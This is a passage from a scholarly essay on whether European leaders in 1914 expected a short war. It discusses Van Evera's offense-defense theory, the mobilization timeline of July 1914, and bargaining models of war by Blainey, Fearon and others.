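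Insurance and sugar would have been useful even in a war of three months, because trade could have collapsed in the first week. The warships are better evidence that the Admiralty was not sure of peace by the new year. Shipyards could not lay some of them down until the last months of 1914, and none would enter service before the middle of 1915. The Admiralty also reasoned that both fleets would lose large ships as the war went on, which would make destroyers more important.

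Still, Churchill could have ordered the destroyers without thinking a long war probable. Running short of destroyers in 1915 would have been much worse than having too many, so even a minister who put the chance of a second year of fighting at one in four might have ordered them. Ordering ships for the summer of 1915 also doesn't show whether he expected fighting in 1918. Someone who expected the war to last twelve or eighteen months underestimated its length by years, but did not share the short-war illusion as historians define it.

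Morgan-Owen also notes that the cabinet agreed to raise a mass army with very little debate. Since the new divisions could not fight until well into 1915, he infers that ministers assumed the war would still be going on. But most of them had not believed Kitchener's forecast, which weakens this inference. They may have approved the new armies because they trusted Kitchener, or because nobody wanted to refuse him men.

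On 3 August, before Britain entered the war, Grey, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that the country would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. He was thinking mainly of the navy and lost trade. The government prepared for a long war within days of deciding to fight, but ministers did not have an army of millions in mind when they made that decision.

British strategists also had a reason to welcome a longer war. Their small expeditionary force could do no more than help prevent another French defeat like that of 1870, and troops from India and the dominions would take months to arrive. Germany would probably win a war that ended in six weeks. The Germans feared a long war, so to some extent both sides expected one to favour Britain and its allies.

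### "Over by Christmas"

The phrase "over by Christmas" is now the most familiar evidence for the short-war illusion, but it concerns the public more than its leaders. The historian Stuart Hallifax, who studied British opinion in 1914, traced the phrase to the recruiting campaign. Some new recruits worried that the fighting would end before they finished training. Morgan-Owen, drawing on Hallifax, suggests that others talked about a short war to help themselves cope with what lay ahead.

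The timing of British enlistment does not fit the idea that men rushed to join a war they expected to be short. Volunteering peaked almost a month after the declaration of war, because few people at first thought that Britain itself was in danger. A man who joined in September could not expect to be trained by Christmas.

The German public also compared 1914 with more than one earlier war. Johannes Burkhardt's essay in the volume that Mitchell reviewed examines the historical comparisons that German intellectuals, statesmen and generals drew that year. The war of 1870 was the closest in memory, and Germans celebrated Sedan every year, which encouraged hopes of another swift victory. But they also likened their position to that of Frederick the Great, who had fought most of Europe for seven years from 1756 and survived.

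### Why leaders who feared a long war took the risk

Mitchell raised the most awkward question for Förster, which is why Moltke kept the plan and urged the government to fight whenever a crisis offered the chance if he expected a long war that Germany would probably lose. Mitchell thought Förster had no satisfactory answer, and noted that Förster repeatedly said a firm judgment would have to wait for more research.

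In a later essay quoted by Morgan-Owen, Förster argues that officers took the risk partly to keep "their elevated position in German society". That position depended on their claim to deliver victories. If they had admitted that they could no longer win a European war, they would have had to explain why Germany should honor and pay them as it did. This is a plausible motive for staying silent about the odds, but it does not by itself explain why Moltke wanted a war soon, since an army can keep its prestige for a long time in peace.

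A second reason was that the staff saw no acceptable way to fight a long war. Frederick had survived by avoiding battle, but The American Interest points out that this lengthened his war and left Prussia economically exhausted. German officers expected to lose if they fought like that against richer enemies, so they staked everything on a quick victory over France.

Time pressed on them too. Moltke said of war in December 1912 "the sooner, the better", and his staff thought that Russia would be too strong by 1917. A simple calculation shows how a pessimist could come to favor war. Suppose an officer gave Germany one chance in three of winning in 1914 and one in ten in 1917. These numbers are invented, as no German officer is known to have written down such odds. Let *q* be the probability that war would come by 1917 if Germany kept the peace in 1914, and suppose that he valued lasting peace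 as highly as victory. His chance of a good outcome was then:

fight now: 1/3

wait: (1 − *q*) + *q*/10

Fighting now gave him the better chance only if *q*, the probability he assigned to a later war, was above about 0.74. By Stein's account, many officers thought a later war more likely than that, because the General Staff had become fatalistic and saw war as inevitable. That belief could lead a man to favor a war he expected to lose, even though the same odds would otherwise have been a strong argument for peace.

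The result also depends on how much he wanted victory. If he valued victory twice as highly as peace, he would have chosen war once *q* passed about 0.42. This is close to Lieber's reading, in which German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and accepted the losses this would bring. *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), a set of notes on his article by Knowledge Should Be Free, lists his main evidence about the July crisis. By 1911 or 1912 the Germans were almost certain that Britain would join a continental war, so they had no serious hope of its neutrality when they asked for it on 30 July 1914. Officers welcomed the news that Russia and France were mobilizing, since the government could then present the war as defensive. Lieber also found that the officers who knew most about the likely length of the war were among the keenest to start it.

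Lieber's account of the plan itself is weaker. He relied partly on Zuber for his claim that Germany had no blueprint for quick victory, and he described the opening offensives as a way to gain as much ground as possible before a war of attrition. Moltke's own statements do not support this. As the war began, he told the Bavarian envoy that he wanted to knock France out of it.

Civilian leaders are a separate problem for Lieber's argument, because Bethmann did not plainly want a general war. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, argues that he took a "calculated risk". Bethmann backed an Austrian attack on Serbia and hoped the war would stay in the Balkans, but accepted the danger of fighting France and Russia because a crisis might split the Entente. On this account, the illusion of 1914 was about how many countries would fight, not how long. Bethmann could expect Austria to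 beat Serbia quickly without believing that a European war would be quick. He was gloomy in private that July. His assistant Kurt Riezler wrote in his diary that Bethmann called the policy a leap in the dark, though historians have questioned whether Riezler later rewrote his entries for that month.

Later events suggest that governments did not need a short-war illusion to go to war. The Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all joined after the slaughter of August 1914 had made clear how destructive the fighting was. Morgan-Owen uses them to show that leaders could know this and still think war necessary or profitable. Italy is a doubtful example, however. When it agreed to enter the war in April 1915, it arranged a loan of only about £50 million from Britain, which suggests that its ministers expected a short campaign even after eight months of fighting elsewhere.

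Jack Snyder replied the following year to Lieber's challenge to his theory of offensive war plans. *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008) contains their debate over whether the new research undermines defensive realism, the theory that states mainly seek security and often fight because their precautions frighten one another. Snyder's earlier work already allowed for much of Lieber's evidence, because it claimed that German planners stopped writing about the dangers, not that they were ignorant of them. Moltke warned the Kaiser of a long struggle with France in 1905 and planned for a short one in 1911. His case fits Snyder's account better than Farrar's, in which leaders were under an illusion, or Lieber's, in which they went to war with their eyes open.

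## How belief in the attacker's advantage may have helped cause the war

The younger Moltke could expect a hard war and still think Germany safer attacking than waiting. Political scientists argue that governments fight more readily when the attacker has the advantage, or when leaders believe, as Moltke did, that attacking is safer. The offense-defense balance is their term for how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it, given the technology and geography of the time. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) applied this argument to 1914 and concluded that a mistaken faith in attack was a principal cause of the war.

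Van Evera thought many leaders expected an easy victory, but his argument does not depend on all of them expecting one. A government that believes attacks usually succeed may hope to conquer its neighbor, but it must also fear that the neighbor will conquer it. Moltke's private doubts about beating France therefore count only against the part of the argument about hope of conquest, because he still feared what the Russian army could do to Germany by 1917.

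### Five dangers

Van Evera described five dangers that arise when leaders believe in the attacker's advantage, and looked for each of them in 1914.

Belief in the attacker's advantage makes foreign policy more aggressive. Conquest seems easier, and a state that doubts it can hold its borders wants more land and closer allies to protect itself. Many Germans thought their country had to expand or collapse. Bethmann Hollweg wondered aloud whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Some of this talk was insincere. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, then foreign secretary, admitted in 1910 that nobody would start a war if Germany did not. Van Evera argues that the public still took the danger seriously and pushed the government to take risks, whatever ministers privately thought.

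Leaders also feel a stronger pull to move first. Van Evera argues that this incentive depends on how long a state can hide its preparations, how much a head start would change the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory the better ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, a government gains nothing by going first. Joffre told the French cabinet that once Germany had begun to mobilize, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up its reservists. That is roughly a day's march for infantry, so he was assuming that a French army slightly behind in its preparations could hardly slow the Germans.

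Belief in the attacker's advantage also makes small changes in military strength look more alarming. If a somewhat larger army can overrun a somewhat smaller one, a state that is falling behind has a "window" in which to fight before it is too late. Russia's Great Program of 1913–14 was to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent in four years. On 18 July 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote to one of his ambassadors that once the expansion was complete, Russia would crush Germany by sheer numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose.

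When leaders believe that attackers have the advantage, diplomacy becomes more reckless. A government may try a fait accompli, which leaves others to choose between accepting it and fighting, because the gains seem worth the risk. Rivals who also believe that conquest is easy think their own safety is at stake and react more strongly. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later, partly to forestall mediation. Bethmann Hollweg's assistant Riezler thought the Entente would get over the shock if Germany was friendly afterward. Russian leaders feared that Germany and Austria-Hungary would go on from Serbia to dominate Bulgaria and then Constantinople, which controlled Russia's way out of the Black Sea.

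Finally, governments keep more secrets, because an enemy who learns of a plan may be able to strike first or block it. The German General Staff hid the planned attack on Liège from Bethmann Hollweg and perhaps from the Kaiser. Van Evera suspects that this secrecy explains why German diplomats never told the other powers plainly that if Germany mobilized, it would invade its neighbors at once. British ministers spent the last days of July on proposals that assumed armies could mobilize and then wait.

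### The orders of 25 July to 4 August

The July crisis moved quickly once governments started giving military orders. The table shows how soon their opponents learned of these orders, using Van Evera's times.

| Date | Order or act | What opponents knew |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia begins preliminary measures in secret | Berlin had reports early on 26 July and was sure by the afternoon of 27 July |
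| 25–30 July | France takes preliminary measures, step by step | Germany probably learned of them about two days late |
| 29 July | Russia orders mobilization against Austria-Hungary only | Russia had announced it the day before |
| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders general mobilization | Berlin heard rumors that night and had confirmation at 11:45 the next morning |
| 31 July, 1 p.m. | Germany orders preliminary measures, then sends ultimatums to Russia and France | Germany told both governments |
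| 1 August | Germany and France order general mobilization, and Germany declares war on Russia | Both orders were public |
| 2 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium | Belgium refused the next morning |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium | Britain declared war that night |

The Russian measures of 25–26 July recalled some reservists and prepared the frontier districts without formally mobilizing the army. Russian generals were in a hurry partly because Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing, and they did not want that to happen again. In *New Light on 1914?*, a 2017 forum with Jervis and others, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Russians knew how risky the early measures were, since otherwise they could have taken them openly.

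Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, then tried to pressure Austria-Hungary alone. His generals told him they had no plan for a partial mobilization and that improvising one would ruin the railway timetables for a general mobilization. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulty because they expected Germany to attack and did not want to leave the German frontier open. This left Russia to choose between mobilizing everywhere and backing down.

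The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, felt he could not ask Russia to delay mobilizing, because Russia could have answered that Germany would be ready sooner and because he thought mobilizing was a reasonable precaution. Van Evera adds that Grey could not ask Russia to limit itself to defensive preparations, because the Russian army had only offensive plans.

In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that historians date to 28 or 29 July, Moltke (1914) warned that Germany's position was growing worse from day to day as Russia and France prepared for war. But at about three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day, Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia, saying that "every hour of delay" helped the Russians.

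Van Evera estimates that a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing before an opponent who would otherwise have gone first. At Joffre's rate, those days would have been worth 20 to 48 miles of French territory. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, said that Russia might lose before it had time to draw its sword.

Not everyone accepted this reasoning. The Prussian war minister, Falkenhayn, thought that Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and Austria-Hungary and still finish before them. On 30 July the French cabinet ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometers (six miles) behind the frontier so that Britain would see Germany as the aggressor. By Joffre's estimate, half a day's delay in mobilizing would lose about as much ground. French ministers took his warnings seriously enough to prepare, but they valued British support more.

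### The hope that others would give way

Some German leaders expected neighboring states to join or yield to the stronger side, a behavior political scientists call bandwagoning. The opposite is balancing, in which states combine against whichever power threatens them most. Bandwagoning makes conquest easier because an aggressor gains friends with each success, rather than enemies as it would under balancing.

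Moltke warned the Belgians in 1913 that small countries should rally to the strong if they wanted to stay independent. He also thought Britain would avoid war with Germany for fear of losing its command of the sea to the United States. Jagow said early in 1914 that the German fleet would make the British hesitate to protect France.

Belgium was a good test of whether a much weaker neighbour would give in to Germany. Germany's ultimatum of 2 August promised to respect Belgium's independence and pay for any damage if Belgium let the German army through. On 3 August Moltke was still counting on an understanding, but Belgium refused and fought. The invasion then won over many British politicians who had been reluctant to fight for France. Van Evera thinks Britain would have joined the war anyway, but that the invasion sped up its decision.

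The Germans also hoped for help from Italy, Romania, Sweden and even Japan. Sweden stayed neutral, Japan declared war on Germany in August 1914, and Italy and Romania later joined the Entente. The Ottoman Empire did side with Germany, but its leaders wanted protection from Russia, so their choice looks more like balancing against Russia.

How much the hope of British neutrality influenced German policy is harder to judge. Keir Lieber's evidence suggests that the Germans had for years expected Britain to fight, but on 26 July Jagow said he was sure it would not. Bethmann Hollweg's telegram of 30 July, in which he changed course, suggests that Berlin had shared Jagow's view. Van Evera attributes the change to Grey's warning that Britain would probably intervene, while Trachtenberg attributes it to the news that Russia was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary. Both the warning and the news had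 reached Berlin by the evening of 29 July, so the telegram alone cannot show which mattered more.

### Whether anyone mobilized to get in first

A preemptive war starts because one side believes its enemy is about to strike and wants to move first. Van Evera looked for this motive in five decisions: the three Russian orders, the French preliminary measures and the German attack on Liège. He had little direct evidence of it, but the governments tried to hide every decision except Russia's partial mobilization. Sazonov wrote in his memoirs that Germany could call up many reservists quietly by personal notice, and that Russia had to offset this by acting in good time. He seems to have thought that Russia could mobilize in secret, until the German ambassador brought one of the red posters calling up reservists to the foreign ministry on the morning of 31 July.

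Russia's secrecy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Russian foreign ministry's record gives another reason for it, which was to avoid worsening relations with Germany. An army as slow to assemble as Russia's also benefits from starting early, even if it is only meant to defend and its opponent is making no secret preparations.

In his reply to Trachtenberg, the political scientist Dale Copeland further objects that the French and Russians mobilized because they were convinced, correctly, that Germany would go to war within days. If so, the orders were precautions against a war that was already coming, though leaders would still have had reason to worry about losing a day.

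Liège is the best example of a real first-move advantage. Germany needed the city's bridges and tunnels intact, and the Belgians would have strengthened the defenses as soon as they mobilized, so once Germany decided on war it had to strike at once. But this incentive came from Germany's own plan, and it affected the timing of the invasion more than the decision to fight. Van Evera concludes cautiously that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

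### Trachtenberg on losing control

Van Evera blames the beliefs behind the railway timetables. His version is more careful than popular accounts, in which the timetables themselves forced statesmen into war as they tried to step back, which the historian A.J.P. Taylor called "war by timetable". Van Evera also defends statesmen whom historians have called incompetent, because they had to make decisions in days with poor information and could not undo the reactions their mistakes provoked.

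Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures cut short diplomacy that was about to succeed. He points out that no government had said much about terms that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia sovereign. Grey made his most useful offers on 29 and 31 July. On the 31st he was prepared to tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but Russia had already ordered general mobilization.

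His other objection is that the military measures had brought about the negotiations. Bethmann Hollweg had thought the Russians were bluffing, and he pressed Austria-Hungary to compromise only when Russia began to mobilize. Without that threat, there might have been no talks for the general mobilization to cut short. A warning has to carry some risk of war to be believable, so it will sometimes lead to war.

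Trachtenberg's argument weakens the idea that soldiers took control from civilians, but it leaves much of Van Evera's case intact. He accepts that Germany could not wait while Russia prepared, because the Schlieffen Plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. If Germany had planned to defend both frontiers, Russian mobilization could still have frightened Bethmann Hollweg into negotiating, and he would have had weeks instead of hours to do it.

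Trachtenberg and Van Evera disagree more about what leaders understood. Trachtenberg stresses that the Russians knew Germany might respond to their early measures and that events could then move very fast. Van Evera cites evidence that Sazonov left his talks with German officials believing that German mobilization did not mean war. Sazonov may have known that mobilizing was dangerous without knowing that the German army would invade Belgium within days.

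### The reading that Germany chose war

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war and had wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. On this reading, Bethmann Hollweg waited for the Russian general mobilization so that Germany would appear to be defending itself, and the speed of the crisis mattered little. Later versions differ on how deliberate the choice was. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish accounts of a planned war from accounts of an inadvertent one, which include the "calculated risk" that Jarausch attributes to Bethmann Hollweg.

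There is strong evidence that German leaders thought in terms of preventive war. Jagow recalled after the war that in May 1914 Moltke had asked him to pursue a policy of provoking a war soon. Bethmann Hollweg admitted in February 1918 that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive one. He blamed the generals' claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

Trachtenberg answers that French leaders thought in similar terms. Castelnau wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because an early peace would leave it as strong as before. Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker reply that the likeness is superficial. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one in which Austria-Hungary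 punished Serbia, whereas France and Russia would have preferred peace. Schuker adds that the French and Russian soldiers who thought this way had little power over policy.

Copeland has the stronger case about the decisions of July, since Poincaré wrote after the fighting had begun. But if the Germans chose war deliberately, that weakens only part of Van Evera's theory. The incentive to move first and the misunderstandings caused by secrecy become less important, while the fear of Russia's growth becomes more important. That fear made most sense to people who thought a larger Russian army could break into Germany. Van Evera therefore says his conclusion holds whichever side is right about German aims. However, because his theory fits both accounts, it cannot help historians decide between them.

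Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, raise a more serious difficulty by asking why the conditions that supposedly caused the war in 1914 did not cause one in the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 or 1912–13. European officers admired the offensive throughout those years, and Germany would have had a better chance of winning earlier, when Russia was weak after its defeat by Japan.

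Van Evera would answer that the belief became more dangerous as other things changed. Russia's new program made Germany's window of opportunity look shorter, and a quarrel over Serbia, unlike a colonial dispute, guaranteed that Austria-Hungary would fight beside Germany. Between 1911 and 1913 the French, Russian and German staffs had also committed themselves more firmly to early attacks. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the cult of the offensive one condition among several, and it does not explain why Germany held back in the winter of 1912–13, when Moltke already wanted war.

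### False beliefs and real advantages

The belief that conquest is easy can start a war whether or not it is true, but its truth affects what kind of war follows and what could prevent it. If attackers really had the advantage in 1914, Joffre's fears were justified and mobilizing early was prudent. Better information would not have calmed anyone, and governments would have needed stronger defenses or an agreement to keep armies away from the frontiers. If the belief was false, leaders who understood firepower and railways could have waited safely. Wars should also be short and have clear winners when the belief is true, rather than becoming long wars of attrition like the First World War.

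The belief in 1914 that attackers had the advantage was mostly false, though territory was easier to take in the first month than later, as Germany's gains in Belgium and France showed. Leaders wrongly assumed that taking ground would lead to winning the war. Tannenberg suggests that German fears of Russia were also exaggerated, though Austria-Hungary's defeats in Galicia gave them some basis.

One war cannot prove a general theory, especially one that theorists developed with that war in mind, as Levy and Vasquez point out. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, therefore tested his ideas on three longer histories: Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789. He now listed ten effects of easy conquest that lead to war. He concluded that war becomes more likely when conquest is easy, that changes in the offense-defense balance can greatly raise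 or lower the danger, and that the theory explains a wide range of behavior and applies to many real cases.

The wider survey addresses the criticism that he relied on a single war, but it has its own weakness. Historians of 1914 still disagree about how easy leaders thought conquest would be, even with private letters, memoirs and staff papers to consult. There is less evidence of what leaders believed in ancient China and much of the nineteenth century, and a scholar who already knows which periods were violent can easily conclude that attackers must have had the advantage in them.

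## Optimism about quick victory in other wars: Blainey and his critics

Unlike Van Evera, who began with 1914, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey started from all wars between states since 1700. He published *The Causes of War* in 1973, the same year as Farrar's book on the short-war illusion, and argued that the hopes of quick victory in 1914 were not unusual. According to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, the 2025 edition adds the recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, which he thinks support his theory.

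### Blainey's argument

Blainey held that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength. If both knew who would win, the weaker would normally give the stronger most of what it wanted without fighting. Battles settle the disagreement, so a war ends when both sides again agree on who is stronger. On this view, a decisive battle brings peace quickly, while a stalemate leaves both sides with reasons to keep fighting.

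Blainey stated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. In the preface of 2025, quoted by Ned K. (2026) in a review for an Australian communist website, he writes that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism" and that each side expected victory. His publisher's summary allows for wars in which one side expected to win and the other only to avoid defeat. A review from the Hoover Institution quotes a weaker version, that before each war at least one of the nations "miscalculated its bargaining power". Hardly any war could refute this version, because in nearly every war at least one side does worse than it expected.

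Blainey's older cases include France and Prussia in 1870 and Russia and Japan in 1904. Other examples of hopes for a short war are easy to find. Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 expecting one great battle and a quick peace, but the Tsar refused to negotiate even after the French took Moscow. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Abraham Lincoln called for 75,000 men to serve three months, and the war lasted four years. Lincoln's call is weaker evidence than it looks, because the law limited militia service to three months.

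Blainey listed seven things that leaders consider when they judge their chances:

- the strength of the armies where they would fight
- what other states would do
- unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country
- how well people remember what war is like
- nationalism and ideology
- whether the economy could sustain a war
- the personality and experience of the people deciding

Leaders can be wrong about any of these, and Blainey thought their errors usually made them too hopeful. He blamed patriotic fervor, crowds, and rulers who surround themselves with people who agree with them. He did not share the belief of many nineteenth-century British liberals that more trade and knowledge would cure the problem, and he thought their hope reflected how safe Britain was.

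### Optimism and the room for a settlement

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why optimism should lead to fighting when both sides know that war is expensive. He imagined two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each at least $31 is better for both. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

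The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1. State A thinks it would win a war with probability pA, while its rival B puts A's chance at pB. The war would cost them cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. A expects pA − cA from fighting and will accept no less. B expects (1 − pB) − cB, so the most it will concede to A is pB + cB. No settlement suits both when A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, which means:

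pA − pB > cA + cB

The left side is the disagreement about strength, and the right side is the total cost of fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, they disagree by 0.3.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No settlement suits both |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Any share for A from 0.5 to 0.6 suits both |

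The two sides disagree about strength by the same amount in both rows. In the upper row they fight because they expect small losses, as they would if they expected a short war. If each side lost the equivalent of 0.04 of the prize per month of fighting, it would lose 0.1 in two and a half months and 0.2 in five. These rivals could settle if they expected the war to last more than three and three-quarter months, but not if they expected a shorter one.

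The belief cannot cause a war by itself in this model. If A and B agree about their relative strength, the left side is zero and any cost at all leaves room for a deal. But even if both make the same mistake about the length of the war, that mistake shrinks the room for a settlement from both ends.

Fearon also thought Blainey's explanation was incomplete. Rivals who disagree about their relative strength could compare what they know, so a theory has to explain why they don't. Fearon argued that each has reasons to lie or keep quiet. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It could have shown the Russians that they were overconfident,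 but only by giving up secrets that would help it in a war. The Russians made no real concessions because they did not think the Japanese would dare to attack.

Fearon's other main explanation fits the younger Moltke better. By the condition above, someone who expects a long and ruinous war should prefer to negotiate. But a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep a bargain later. Russia could have promised in 1914 never to use its larger army against Germany, but no German general would have relied on that promise.

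### Whether rational rivals can both be optimistic

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay went further than Fearon and argued that mutual optimism could not lead rational states to fight. They explained why with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to compare dice, the higher number wins and both pay a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens.

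Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can't win either, and only players with sixes would still play. They would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays. Similarly, a state whose rival is ready to fight should conclude that the rival knows something it does not, and lower its own expectations of winning.

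Their proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can always have a peaceful settlement instead. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that this lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. Belgium could not do that to Germany in 1914. They also worked out that if a state content with the status quo could always reopen talks after a refusal, it would never concede anything and its rival could do nothing about it.

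Slantchev and Tarar preferred a model in which war comes from a gamble. A state holds something that a challenger wants, and does not know whether the challenger's chance of winning a war is 0.7 or 0.4. The holder makes one offer, and the challenger accepts or fights. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and war costs each side 0.1. An offer of 0.6 would satisfy even a strong challenger and leave the holder 0.4. An offer of 0.3 would satisfy only a weak one, leaving the holder 0.7 if the challenger accepts and 0.2 if it fights, or 0.45 on average. The holder therefore does better with the low offer, which leads to war whenever the challenger is strong.

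If each side loses 0.2 by fighting, the safe offer is 0.5, which leaves the holder 0.5. The low offer is still worth only 0.45 on average, so the holder makes the safe offer. Expecting a short war with small losses therefore makes a government more willing to risk war in bargaining, even when a settlement is possible.

Slantchev and Tarar count this as war through mutual optimism, because the holder thought the challenger might well be weak and the challenger knew it was strong. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that the holder was optimistic about its offer, not about winning. By their definition, both sides are optimistic when the values they put on fighting add up to more than the prize. In the example, the values add up to less, since the challenger's is 0.6 and the holder's, based on an average estimate of the challenger's chances, is 0.35. The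 two sides fought even though both would have preferred a settlement giving the challenger 0.62.

Fey and Ramsay compare this to an office that two students share, where either can switch on the light. Someone who sees both students there with the light on might wrongly conclude that it took both of them to switch it on. Likewise, they argue, one optimistic state is enough to create a risk of war.

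Part of this quarrel is about definitions, since both pairs of scholars agree that hidden information can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay have the better case that war does not require optimism on both sides. But their 2007 proof has little bearing on real crises, in which an attacker does not need its victim's consent. They also claim that the result still holds when leaders make some errors of reasoning, such as taking information at face value. Blainey, however, was writing about leaders carried away by moods, and he would hardly have expected them to reason as the proof requires.

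### Disputes that ended in peace

A more practical weakness is that Blainey drew most of his evidence from wars. To show that optimism causes war, he would also need to show that it was rarer in disputes that governments settled. If both sides were optimistic before eight in ten wars and in eight in ten peaceful crises, their optimism would not help us predict which disputes would end in fighting.

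Some peaceful crises do fit Blainey's theory, because the weaker side knew that it was weaker. In 1898 French and British forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France withdrew because its navy could not match Britain's. Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909 because its army had not recovered from the war with Japan. The European crises of 1911 to 1913 are harder for his theory to explain, because soldiers in Paris and Berlin were each fairly confident of beating the other, yet their governments kept the peace. States have also fought without much hope of winning, as Belgium did in 1914 and Finland against the Soviet Union in 1939.

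The evidence about what leaders felt is also uneven, because historians search the papers of governments that went to war much more thoroughly than those of governments that did not. A confident remark that looks foolish after a long war is more likely to be remembered than one made in a crisis that passed. Some of these remarks were also bluffs, and leaders had just as much reason to bluff in crises that ended peacefully.

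### Wargames and hypothetical crises

Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by putting many people in the same dispute and seeing who attacks. In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues reported a wargame that about 200 volunteers played over a computer network. Each player led a country in dispute with a neighbor over diamonds on their border, and could negotiate, arm or attack. Before the game, the players predicted their rank among all 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but the men on average expected to do better than that.

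*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) reports that men were overconfident and women were not, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This is better evidence than a case study because the researchers knew how well each player had actually done, so they could measure overconfidence and not just confidence. But the players may have attacked because they were trying to win a game, with no lives at stake.

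To deal with the first problem, the team gave 130 men at a Californian university three written crises in 2007: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban revival in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. Acting as US president, the men chose in each crisis whether to make concessions, negotiate or use force. The researchers scored each choice from 1 to 3 and added up the scores. The men also rated how likely their chosen policy was to succeed, from 0 to 10, and those who gave higher ratings tended to choose more aggressive policies.

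This result is harder to interpret. Nobody can know whether a policy in an invented crisis would have worked, so the study could measure confidence but not overconfidence. The men were also rating a policy they had just picked, and someone who has decided to send in special forces may talk himself into believing they will succeed. Neither experiment tested whether people expect wars to be short.

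### How long wars last

The Correlates of War project, the standard dataset, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. By its dates, half ended within about four or five months, and roughly three in ten lasted more than a year. A leader who expects a short war is therefore often right, at least about its length.

The median war before 1914 lasted about five months, and only about one in five lasted more than a year. These figures would have supported a general staff's plans for a short war, but they were a poor guide to a war among five great powers. Most of those wars involved two states, or one strong state and a weak one. Only the Crimean War of 1853–56 had set several great powers against another, and it lasted more than two years.

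The dataset does not record what leaders expected, so it cannot show what share of hopes for a short war came true. The table compares some well-known cases. Its entries for 2003 and 2022 follow *Why every war thinks it'll be different, and isn't*, an unsigned scndsource essay that cites American and European intelligence for Russia's expectations.

| Attack | What the attacker hoped for | What happened |
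|---|---|---|
| Prussia on Austria, 1866 | A decision in one campaign | Victory in seven weeks |
| Germany on France, 1940 | A quick defeat of the Allied armies | France gave up after six weeks, Britain fought on |
| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | Victory within months | Nearly four years of war and defeat |
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Victory within days | Victory in six days, also over Jordan and Syria |
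| Iraq on Iran, 1980 | Victory within weeks | Nearly eight years and no gain |
| United States and allies on Iraq, 2003 | Quick collapse and easy rebuilding | Baghdad fell in three weeks, then years of insurgency |
| Russia on Ukraine, 2022 | Kyiv within days | Still fighting more than three years later |

The famous cases are a poor sample, because historians write more about triumphs and disasters than about ordinary wars. They do show that good forecasts were possible. In 1967 American intelligence expected Israel to win in little more than a week. But Engels, who later foresaw a European war of three or four years, mistakenly thought in the summer of 1866 that the Austrians would probably beat the Prussians.

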